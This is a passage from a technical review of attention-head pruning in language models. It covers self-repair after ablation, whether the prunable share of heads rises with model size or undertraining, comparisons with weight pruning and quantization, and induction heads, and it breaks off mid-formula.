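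Pruning by importance scores is meant to keep the heads that matter most. When the rest of the model compensates less for lost heads, mistakes in the ranking do more damage, but this alone does not determine whether the fraction of heads that can be pruned rises or falls with model size. Gupta and colleagues never removed the suppressors, which a real pruning method might remove.

The harm in the largest model would also be hard to see in accuracy. Pythia-12B normally favours the right name by about 4.3 logits, or odds of about 75 to 1. Losing 0.58 logits reduces the odds to about 42 to 1, so the model still picks the right name on a typical prompt. A large model can therefore keep its accuracy after losing important heads, even if it repairs less of the damage than a small one. This is one way to reconcile the trend in Pythia with the flat accuracy curve of OPT-66B.

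It is unclear whether the trend holds for other tasks, because all the prompts come from 30 templates for choosing between names. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports what seems to be the opposite trend for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated up to 63.7% of the benefit that a model gets from a repeated sequence, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large.

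The two studies measured different things. Removing five heads from a large model does less damage to begin with, because they are a smaller part of the relevant group, whereas Gupta and colleagues matched the damage. Heads that were already doing the same work before the ablation could also explain the GPT-2 result, even if none of them changed its output. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads are not self-repaired at all, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

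### Does the model react, or does it lose a counterweight?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already working against the removed signal. In their view, the ablation only makes this opposition visible, so self-repair is not really a reaction to damage. They tested the idea by asking four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct verdict.

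Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is intact, at 0 it contains no information about the verdict, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component $r$ supported the correct verdict, and fitted

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A hypothetical component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same straight line throughout, but an experimenter who saw only these two points would conclude that it had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it.

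Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. If a component responded only once the signal was lost, its response would stay flat and then rise, and a straight line would fit it badly. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the name task followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

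Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation in the cases they checked. This need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as deleting a head does. The bigger limitation is that Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and tested the four larger models on a single task. Backup heads that carry other kinds of information may not respond linearly.

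If later components respond linearly to the removal of a head, however, their response also affects the importance scores used for pruning. The gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output passes through every later component, so it includes their response. A head can therefore get a low score even if it contributes heavily to the answer in the intact model. If the head is pruned, the components that compensate for it become more important than their original scores suggest.

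### Blocks that reverse the previous block

In many models, components normally oppose each other to some extent. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive blocks add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each block tends to reverse part of what the previous block wrote, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. The cosine similarity between the two additions averages about −0.2. For unrelated vectors with 4,096 dimensions, it would almost never fall below −0.1.

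Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one block's addition before the next block read it. The stronger the addition, the more the next block opposed it. When they removed it, the next block sometimes wrote in the same direction as the removed addition, most clearly in the earlier blocks. They found no consistent reversal in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so this mechanism cannot explain the self-repair in GPT-2 small. They did not study Pythia or OPT.

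These corrections make a component's direct and total effects harder to interpret. If the next block normally cancels 60% of what a component writes, removing the component also removes that correction. The stream two blocks later then changes by only 40% of the component's output, even if no backup exists. The direct effect counts the full output, so the other 60% looks like self-repair. The share cancelled also depends on what the component writes, because Patrawala and colleagues found that the next block almost completely cancels some directions and strengthens others. Two heads with outputs of the same length can therefore differ greatly in how much of that output reaches the end of the model.

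## Whether the prunable fraction rises with model size

Larger models may have a larger share of removable heads, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment on the OPT family, 50% of the heads could be skipped on each input at 6.7 billion parameters and 70% at 66 billion. In another, on the Pythia family, the share of heads that could be permanently switched off was about the same at 2.8 billion parameters as at 6.9 billion. Larger models tolerate the loss of individual weights better, and perhaps the loss of whole blocks, but neither result shows whether the same is true of heads.

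### What a fair comparison requires

The claim that larger models have more redundant heads can refer to the number of redundant heads or to their share of all heads. The number usually rises because larger models have more heads. If $K$ of a model's $N$ heads are necessary, its prunable fraction is $1 - K/N$, which rises with size only if $K$ grows more slowly than $N$.

The number of retrieval heads can grow with model size without their share of all heads growing much. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta and colleagues identified 98 retrieval heads for the name task in Pythia-410M and 389 in Pythia-12B, about a quarter of the total in each (384 and 1,440 heads respectively). In the four sizes between them, the share is 21% to 28%.

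Comparing the prunable fraction across model sizes requires models from one family, one method of choosing and removing heads, one set of tests and one tolerance for lost accuracy. A tolerance in percentage points makes weak models look redundant. If the tolerance is 2 points on a test with two answer options, a small model that scores 52% can lose every head and stay within it, because guessing scores 50%. A large model that scores 85% would lose 35 points if it fell to guessing. Setting the tolerance as a share of each model's margin over guessing is fairer.

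The choice of tests can reverse the apparent effect of model size. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, removing the last third of the attention layers lowered the average scores of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B by nearly the same amount (1.8 and 1.7 points). The smaller model lost more on MMLU (7.2 points against 4.1), while the larger model lost more on ARC (4.0 against 1.9). Both models improved by more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and these gains partly offset the losses in both averages.

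Training can differ with size too. All the Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter.

### Learned switches in GPT-2 XL and Pythia

For permanent removal, the closest thing to a fair comparison is in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used one method on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. They gave each head $h$ an on-off switch controlled by a trainable number $\alpha_h$. The head is on if $\sigma(\alpha_h) > 0.5$, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained only the switches, to minimise

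$$\max\bigl(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pruned}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{intact}} - \log r\bigr) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

The first term is zero as long as the pruned model's perplexity is at most $r$ times that of the intact model. They set $r = 1$, which allows no increase in perplexity. The second term rewards turning heads off, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this reward.

They did this once with text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. As a baseline, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five random selections:

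| Model | Heads | Removed for WikiText | Perplexity: intact, pruned, random | Removed for LAMBADA | Accuracy: intact, pruned, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 61% | 10.08, 9.16, 146.82 | 47% | 61.3%, 61.5%, 20.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 39% | 7.56, 7.32, 18.30 | 24% | 74.9%, 75.4%, 36.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 37% | 6.90, 6.73, 17.20 | 24% | 78.1%, 77.6%, 41.0% |

GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, loses the largest share of its heads, but it also differs in architecture and training data, so size may not be the reason. Only the two Pythia models belong to the same family. The switches turned off 396 heads in the smaller Pythia model and 374 in the larger for WikiText, and 249 and 244 for LAMBADA. These differences are small and could be due to chance, since only one set of switches is reported for each model and test.

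Random removal also raised perplexity by similar factors in the two Pythia models, 2.4 in one and 2.5 in the other. Both models have 1,024 heads, but the larger one's heads are wider. Comparing them therefore cannot show what happens when a model grows by adding heads, as OPT does between 6.7 and 66 billion parameters.

These percentages are also not the largest possible. At each of the 1,000 training steps, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared the pruned and intact models on a small batch of text, and they kept the switches from the step with the lowest ratio of pruned to intact loss. The switches from another step may have turned off more heads at an acceptable loss. The switches also adapt the model to the text they are trained on, which probably explains why perplexity on WikiText improved. If so, some of the removed heads were active and slightly harmful on encyclopedia articles.

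The removed heads helped the models recite training data. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro gave each model the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised and counted how often it reproduced the next 32 exactly. After pruning for WikiText, the count fell from 5,540 to 473 in GPT-2 XL, from 20,000 to 2,875 in Pythia-2.8B, and from 20,000 to 3,500 in Pythia-6.9B. Removing heads at random lowered the counts about as much, but it also ruined the models' predictions of ordinary text. All three models would have a smaller prunable fraction if the test counted recitation.

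### Heads skipped on each input

The best evidence that the prunable fraction rises with model size comes from *Polar Sparsity* (2025), a method for speeding up text generation by running only some of the heads on each input. Average accuracy stayed stable with 50% of the heads running in OPT-6.7B and 30% in OPT-66B. That is about 510 of 1,024 heads in the smaller model and 1,380 of 4,608 in the larger, so the total number of heads grows 4.5 times while the number needed for each input grows only 2.7 times.

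Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, however, and the OPT experiments also skipped parts of the feed-forward layers, so the accuracy reflects both kinds of removal. In Llama 2, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models both needed 50% of their heads. The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, needed the most, 62.5%, but it uses grouped-query attention, and the method can only skip whole groups of heads. *Polar Sparsity* suggests that this discards important heads along with unimportant ones, which would explain the higher percentage without any effect of size.

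Barbero and colleagues found a strong attention sink in 73.5% of this Llama 3.1 model's heads, but *Polar Sparsity* could skip only 37.5%. Although some of the difference comes from skipping heads in whole groups, it is another reason not to treat the share of sink heads as the prunable fraction.

*Deja Vu* (2023) reports an even higher share for OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters. The experiment ran the whole model on an input to find the heads with large outputs, then ran it again with only those. On average, the second run could skip up to 80% of the heads. This figure covers all three models, so it doesn't show whether the share changes with model size.

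*Deja Vu* points out that skipping heads on one input is different from pruning them, because different inputs need different heads. If each input needs 30% of the heads but every head is needed by some input, 70% can be skipped on each input but none can be permanently deleted. The rise in OPT could therefore mean that larger models divide the work among more specialised heads, each of which is unnecessary for most inputs.

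### Removing whole blocks

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove $n$ blocks, they chose the $n$ consecutive blocks that together changed the direction of the residual stream least. They deleted these blocks, connected the blocks on either side of the gap, and briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage.

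As Gromov and colleagues removed more blocks, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at about 45% to 55% of the blocks in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. They report that larger and deeper models generally tolerated more pruning. But within Llama 2, a tenfold increase in size shifted the drop by at most 10 percentage points. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B differ by at least that much, although they have the same size and number of blocks.

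Gromov and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the effect of size. The smaller models may have had more training relative to their size, leaving fewer of their parameters unused, or deeper models may still work after losing more blocks in absolute terms. Llama-2-70B has 80 blocks and Llama-2-7B has 32, so a 45% cut removes 36 blocks from the first and 14 from the second. The prunable share would rise with depth only if the number of blocks a model needs grew more slowly than its depth.

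The prunable fraction of blocks also depends heavily on the test. In Llama-2-70B, performance on grade-school mathematics problems and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, began to fall as soon as any blocks were removed. If only a small drop in performance is acceptable, almost no blocks are redundant for these tasks.

We can learn little about heads from block pruning because every block also contains a feed-forward layer, and He and colleagues found that removing these hurts performance much more than removing attention layers. The number of blocks a model can lose before it collapses may therefore depend mainly on its feed-forward layers. If larger models can lose more blocks, it could be because their feed-forward layers are more redundant, even if their heads are not.

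### Removing single weights

The clearest trend with size comes from removing single weights. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, removed half of the weights from nine OPT models, leaving out only the parts that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. For each weight matrix $W$ and a sample of its inputs $X$, their method chooses which weights to keep (the mask $M$, made up of ones and zeros) and new values $\widehat{W}$ for them, so as to minimise

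$$\lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert^2$$

The remaining weights thus change to make up for the missing ones, but the model as a whole gets no further training. Frantar and Alistarh compared this with simply deleting the smallest weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, and the percentages follow from their figures:

| OPT model | Intact | Half removed with SparseGPT | Change | Smallest half removed |
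|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 36.85 | +33% | 193 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 31.58 | +44% | 98 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17.46 | +19% | 17,000 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 13.48 | +8% | 265 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.55 | +6% | 969 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 11.17 | +10% | 12,000 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 9.79 | +2% | 168 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 9.32 | −0.2% | 4,200 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 8.21 | −2% | 43,000 |

With SparseGPT, the performance loss shrinks from about a third in the smallest model to nothing in the two largest. Frantar and Alistarh speculate that larger models have more parameters than they need. But when they deleted the smallest weights instead, larger models generally lost more performance than smaller ones. Both methods removed the same share of weights from the same models and were evaluated on the same test, so the direction of the trend depends on the pruning method. The trend for attention heads could also depend on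 the method if, for example, gradient-based importance scores became more or less accurate in larger models.

Removing half the weights of a matrix need not remove any heads. A head of OPT-66B has about 4.7 million weights and may work just as well with half of them. Deleting the head removes all of them, including the most useful. Frantar and Alistarh note that large structures are much harder to remove than the same number of scattered weights. In ResNet50, an image-recognition network, researchers can easily remove 90% of the individual weights, but removing more than half of the columns without losing accuracy is difficult even with extensive retraining.

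The trend also holds under a mild restriction on which weights to remove. When Frantar and Alistarh removed exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, perplexity rose by 38% in the 2.7-billion-parameter model and by 5% in the largest. This makes a similar trend for heads somewhat more plausible, but pruning heads is far more restrictive, since the millions of weights in each head must be kept or removed together.

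### The results together

The table gives results for heads, attention layers, blocks and weights. "Per input" means that the researchers chose the heads separately for each input. The fourth column gives the loss they either allowed or measured.

| Model and size | Unit removed | Method | Loss | Share removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | Heads | Gradient-based score | Up to 2 points of accuracy | 60% | Bansal and colleagues |
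| OPT-66B | Heads | Gradient-based score | 4 to 7 points of accuracy | 70% | Bansal and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Heads | Learned switches | None allowed in training | 61% (WikiText), 47% (LAMBADA) | *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* |
| Pythia-2.8B | Heads | Learned switches | None allowed in training | 39%, 24% | *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* |
| Pythia-6.9B | Heads | Learned switches | None allowed in training | 37%, 24% | *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* |
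| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 14B | Heads, per input | Best of 12 scores | Within 1% on MMLU | 7.5% to 14.4%, no steady trend | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | Heads, per input | Polar Sparsity | Accuracy "stable" | 50% | *Polar Sparsity* |
| OPT-66B | Heads, per input | Polar Sparsity | Accuracy "stable" | 70% | *Polar Sparsity* |
| Llama-2-7B and 13B | Heads, per input | Polar Sparsity | Accuracy "stable" | 50% in both | *Polar Sparsity* |
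| Llama 3.1 70B | Groups of heads, per input | Polar Sparsity | Accuracy "stable" | 37.5% | *Polar Sparsity* |
| Llama-2-7B and 13B | Attention layers | Last layers first | 1.8 and 1.7 points | 33% | *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* |
| Llama-2-13B and 70B | Attention layers | Cosine similarity | 3.3 and 2.4 points | 50% | He and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Blocks | Similarity, then brief training | Collapse on MMLU | 45% to 55% | Gromov and colleagues |
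| OPT-125M | Weights | SparseGPT | Perplexity up 33% | 50% | Frantar and Alistarh |
| OPT-175B | Weights | SparseGPT | Perplexity down 2% | 50% | Frantar and Alistarh |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found an average of 12% in newer models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The gap between this and the 70% for OPT-66B doesn't establish that redundancy rises steeply with size, because they chose thresholds that zeroed at most about 30% of the heads. Qwen2.5-7B came close to that limit on PIQA, with 28.7%.

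They also searched more narrowly, since most of their scores detect idle heads, such as those with small outputs. The gradient-based score used on OPT-66B also ranks a head low if its output is large but has little effect on the answer. For example, a head that tracks quotation marks may be very active during a science question and still be irrelevant to it. The 70% can include such heads, but a search for small outputs will miss them.

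The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the stricter tolerance. The rounded averages suggest that 50% to 60% of OPT-66B's heads could still be removed with a tolerance of 1 point. OPT-66B had little accuracy to lose on its 14 tasks, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used MMLU, which according to *Polar Sparsity* needs more active heads than most tests. They chose the heads separately for each input, which should have made their percentage higher, not lower. The newer models were also trained differently from OPT-66B, so even if the tests and methods matched, any remaining difference might not come from size.

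### A longer tail and a less replaceable core

A larger share of removable heads in larger models would be compatible with the finding that these models repair less of the damage when they lose important heads. Pruning starts with the least important heads, while the repair experiments remove the most important ones. A larger model could have both a larger share of little-used heads and important heads that are harder to replace.

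In a hypothetical example, a small model has 400 attention heads, of which 200 hardly matter, and a large model has 4,000, of which 2,800 hardly matter. The prunable fraction is about 50% in the small model and 70% in the large one, so the large model is easier to prune. It could also be more fragile when it loses core heads. Suppose the core heads removed from each model contribute 1 logit to the correct answer, and other components restore 0.8 logits in the small model and 0.3 in the large one. The small model then loses 0.2 logits and the large one loses 0.7.

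This is only a hypothesis, and no model family supports both halves over the same range of sizes. Between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, the share of damage repaired fell from 46% to 32%, but the share of removable heads did not grow. In OPT, the share of heads that *Polar Sparsity* could skip grew between 6.7 and 66 billion parameters, but Gupta and colleagues tested OPT only up to 6.7 billion.

The two halves of the hypothesis may also conflict. Some heads in small models get a low importance score because other components compensate for them. If larger models compensate less, similar heads should score higher there, which would shorten the tail of low-scoring heads. The hypothesis therefore works best if the tail consists mostly of heads that are idle or irrelevant to the task, since their low scores don't depend on compensation.

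Removing heads at random cannot settle the question because it takes heads from both the tail and the core. A longer tail would reduce the damage and a less replaceable core would increase it, so the two effects could cancel. Gupta and colleagues removed random halves of the heads and found no steady trend with model size. This result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits the simpler view that neither the tail nor the core changes much.

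A better test would use all six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Experimenters would rank each model's heads on one set of texts, then remove the lowest-ranked heads until the model had lost a fixed share of its margin over guessing on a second set. Starting again from the intact model, they would remove the highest-ranked heads until they had eliminated a fixed amount of direct contribution, and measure how much of it the rest of the model restored. If the hypothesis is right, larger models will lose a larger share of their heads in the first experiment and restore less of the lost contribution in the second. The larger Pythia models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter, so experimenters would still need to check a positive result on models trained with equal tokens per parameter.

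## Whether large models look redundant because they were undertrained

The larger models in a family are often trained on less text for their size, so their redundancy could come from too little training. Bansal and colleagues suggested this for OPT-66B, writing that their results, like other work from 2022, indicate that large language models "may be under-trained". They did not test this, which would have required a model of the same size with more training. The evidence since then is indirect. Models with more training often lose more accuracy when their weights are rounded, but the few experiments on heads and attention layers mostly suggest the opposite.

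Attention heads start with random weights and acquire their functions during training. Patterns that occur in almost every sentence, such as a word's dependence on the one before it, take much less text to learn than rare patterns. If training stops early, a model with thousands of heads may have learned fewer functions than it has heads, and the spare heads can be pruned. With more text, some of those heads would acquire rarer functions, so the prunable fraction should fall as training gets longer.

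### Compute-optimal training

The work that Bansal and colleagues cite is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). It deals with how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They described the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

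where $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to many training runs. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, this fixes the ratio $D/N$, so parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) gives the usual rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

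Training at a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter takes the least computation to reach a given loss, but a model keeps improving well beyond that ratio. Developers often train small models for much longer because they take less computation to run. "Undertrained" can therefore mean either that a smaller model trained on more text would have been a better use of the computation, or that the model would still improve a lot with more training, which can be true at ratios far above 20.

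### Tokens per parameter in OPT, Pythia and Llama

At 20 tokens per parameter, OPT-66B would have needed about 1.3 trillion tokens. The usual figures for OPT are 180 billion tokens in the corpus and 300 billion in the training run, which repeated part of the corpus. The training figure is the better one to use here because $D$ counts the tokens a model processes during training. It gives 4.5 tokens per parameter, while the corpus figure gives 2.7. By either figure, OPT-66B had less than a quarter of the compute-optimal amount.

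| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 300 billion | 4.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 300 billion | 730 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 billion | 107 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300 billion | 43 |
| Pythia-12B | 300 billion | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 trillion | about 2,000 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 16 trillion, if the same as for 8B | about 230 |

Kumar and colleagues report the ratio of training tokens to parameters for Llama 3 8B, and multiplying it by the parameter count gives the token count. Even Llama 3 70B was trained on about 50 times as many tokens per parameter as OPT-66B, which is nearly the same size.

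In the Pythia models, training per parameter falls as size grows. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* uses these models because all sizes were trained on the same texts and the same number of tokens, but this means that tokens per parameter fall by a factor of 29 between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The decline in self-repair across these models could therefore come from less training per parameter as well as from size. The OPT family has the same problem if all its models were trained on 300 billion tokens, because tokens per parameter then fell from 45 to 4.5 between OPT-6.7B and OPT-66B. Between the same two sizes, the share of heads that *Polar Sparsity* could skip rose from 50% to 70%.

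In a family of this kind, larger models should have a larger share of removable heads whether undertraining or size causes the redundancy. The learned switches in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* turned off slightly fewer heads in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-2.8B, which is weak evidence against both explanations. But neither model is undertrained by the compute-optimal standard, so redundancy might still rise steeply at token-to-parameter ratios as low as OPT-66B's.

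### What happens when weights are rounded

The most systematic evidence on training length concerns quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Kumar and colleagues trained models of 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights. The increase in loss, $\delta$, fitted

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where $P$ is the number of bits per weight and the other letters are positive constants. Since $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ were similar, the damage depended mostly on tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it.

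*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in more than 1,500 rounded versions of Pythia models, made from six sizes at 20 points in training. The damage was proportional to

$$\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

With the number of tokens held fixed, the damage is 41% lower in a model ten times as large, since $10^{-0.226} \approx 0.59$. If the tokens also grow tenfold, which keeps tokens per parameter constant, the damage roughly doubles, since $10^{0.525-0.226} \approx 2$. An experimenter who compared only fully trained Pythia models would therefore conclude that size makes a model more robust, although the same formula predicts the opposite at equal tokens per parameter. Comparisons of attention head redundancy across model sizes could be misleading in a similar way.

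The formula also gives a stricter standard for training than the compute-optimal one. It predicts that a model with 70 billion parameters needs over 17 trillion tokens before rounding to 4 bits raises its loss by 0.2. By this standard, even Llama 3 70B might count as slightly undertrained.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) disputes that the number of tokens is the main cause of the damage from rounding. It points instead to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which developers usually lower towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early in training, then stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was steady. The damage rose sharply only when the learning rate fell.

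They then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate. At several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, they branched off a copy and lowered its learning rate to finish training. Rounding damaged the finished models by similar amounts, despite their different token counts. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original learning rate schedule, the damage did grow with the number of tokens. When they instead kept the rate constant and lowered it at the end, the damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and not at all at 160 million.

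Intermediate checkpoints are therefore poor substitutes for models given shorter training runs. Halfway through a Pythia run, the learning rate is still high, whereas it would be low in a run planned to end at that point. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* relies on such checkpoints, so its formula may partly reflect the effect of the falling learning rate.

These results are about the precision of weights, and it is uncertain how far they apply to heads. Rounding slightly changes almost every weight, including those in the most important heads, whereas pruning removes the least important heads and leaves the rest unchanged. Long training could make a model's active heads more sensitive to small errors without making its idle heads useful. Frantar and Alistarh found that larger OPT models lose less performance when half their weights are removed. This is somewhat closer to head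 pruning, but it has the same confound, because larger OPT models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

### Removing heads at different stages of training

Michel and colleagues tested this most directly on heads in 2019. They trained a small German-to-English translation model with eight heads per attention layer, and after every pass through the training data they removed heads in steps of 10%, least important first. In the first two passes, the translation score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the intact model's score at that stage.

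The model with the least training had the fewest removable heads, which is the opposite of what undertraining predicts. Michel and colleagues conclude that the important heads are determined early in training, though not immediately. However, the tolerance was generous and the model was tiny by current standards. Redundancy may also rise at first, as the model comes to rely mostly on some heads, and fall later as the others learn rarer functions. Forty passes over a small collection of translated sentences might be too little training to reach the second stage.

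*Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) reports that a measure of attention redundancy in GPT-2 also rises during training, from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000. The released GPT-2 scored 0.84. The measure compares each attention layer's output with the residual stream before it. These results agree with Michel and colleagues' result, but the measure doesn't involve removing anything from the model, so a layer with a high score may still be necessary.

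More training did not appear to make attention layers harder to remove in comparisons of Llama 2 with Llama 3, which Meta trained on far more text. Llama 3 lost slightly less accuracy than Llama 2 after losing the same number of attention layers, both in He and colleagues' results at 70 billion parameters and in Tropeano and colleagues' results on BoolQ at 7 and 8 billion. If undertraining explained the redundancy, Llama 3 should have lost clearly more. These small differences do not show that training increased redundancy, because the two generations also differ in their data and partly in their design.

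Training can also change how well a model compensates for lost heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tracks four Pythia models on the name task over the course of training. The strength of the copy-suppression heads broadly followed the overshoot, sometimes growing and then levelling off or declining. Since these heads contribute to self-repair, the same retrieval head could look redundant at one stage of training and important at another, even if its output did not change. The experiment measured suppression only in undamaged models, so it does not show how often this happens.

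### Idle heads after long training

Many heads can be idle even in heavily trained models. Llama-3.1-8B belongs to a generation trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter at this size, yet almost half of its heads have a strong attention sink. On MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero a larger share of its heads than in their average model. Voita and colleagues describe their translation models as fully trained, yet they could remove most of the heads that process the source sentence and more than a third of the others without a noticeable loss in quality.

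Models also learn dormancy, since attention sinks develop only with enough training. A head that is dormant because it has learned to ignore irrelevant text differs from one that never learned a function, and more training would not necessarily make the first kind active.

Longer training may even increase the share of heads that are idle at any one time. If a head gradually specialises in program code, a test on Wikipedia articles will show more redundancy after longer training, even though the head has become more useful. Such specialisation would raise the share of heads that can be skipped on each input and lower the share that can be permanently deleted without harming any task. The undertraining explanation also predicts that longer training will lower the second share, but it gives no reason for the first to rise, so an experiment has to measure both to tell the explanations apart.

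### An experiment that varies size and training separately

To separate the causes, experimenters would have to train models of several sizes on several amounts of text and prune them all in the same way. With sizes and token counts that each grow by a factor of four, the grid contains models of different sizes with the same number of tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | 8 billion tokens | 32 billion | 128 billion | 512 billion |
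|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 20 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 1.6 billion | 5 | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| 6.4 billion | 1.25 | 5 | 20 | 80 |

They could then fit the prunable fraction $F$ of each model to

$$F = a + b\,\ln N + c\,\ln D$$

If only tokens per parameter matter, $b$ is positive and $c = -b$. If only size matters, $b$ is positive and $c$ is zero. Where every model has the same $D$, as in Pythia, the last term is constant and we can't distinguish the two cases. We can distinguish them using models with the same number of tokens per parameter, because $F$ then stays the same in the first case and rises with size in the second.

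The learning rate has to fall to the same final level in all 12 models before pruning. Experimenters could save computation by training each size once at a constant rate, then branching off at each token count to lower the rate and finish training, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did. All heads should have the same width, so that larger models have more heads. The tolerance should be a fixed relative increase in loss on held-out text, since the smallest models would score close to chance on many multiple-choice tests. That text should include prose, code and several languages, or heads that specialise in a missing kind of text will look redundant.

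Even if experimenters trained all 12 models separately, the grid would take about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than a third of what it took to train OPT-66B. None of the models would have 66 billion parameters, but some would have as few tokens per parameter as OPT-66B. If $c$ were close to zero even among these, undertraining would probably not explain why OPT-66B can lose heads.

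## Whether the heads that survive pruning are induction heads

Induction heads let a model continue a pattern that appears only in its prompt, and they are obvious candidates for the heads a model still relies on when more than half of its heads are pruned. In OPT-66B, the heads that survive pruning continue such patterns more than the heads pruned first, but important heads and induction heads overlap only partly. Experiments on other models suggest that induction heads matter less for learning from solved examples in the prompt as models grow, at least up to 7 billion parameters.

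### How an induction head works

Suppose a text of random words begins to repeat, as in "cup seven blue fish cup seven blue". At the second "blue", an induction head attends to "fish", the word that followed "blue" the first time, and raises its logit. This works for any words, even in sequences that never occurred in training.

The induction head has to find "fish" by the word before it, but at first the residual stream at "fish" contains no information about "blue". A head in an earlier layer adds this information by copying from each token to the next. The key of "fish" can then match the query of the second "blue". This normally takes two attention layers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

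Researchers look for induction heads with random tokens, which a model cannot predict from its training data. Bansal and colleagues used 100 sequences of 25 to 223 different tokens and repeated each one four times. Let $L$ be the length of the sequence, $x_i$ the token at position $i$, and $a^h_{i \to j}$ the attention weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it processes position $i$. The head's prefix-matching score is

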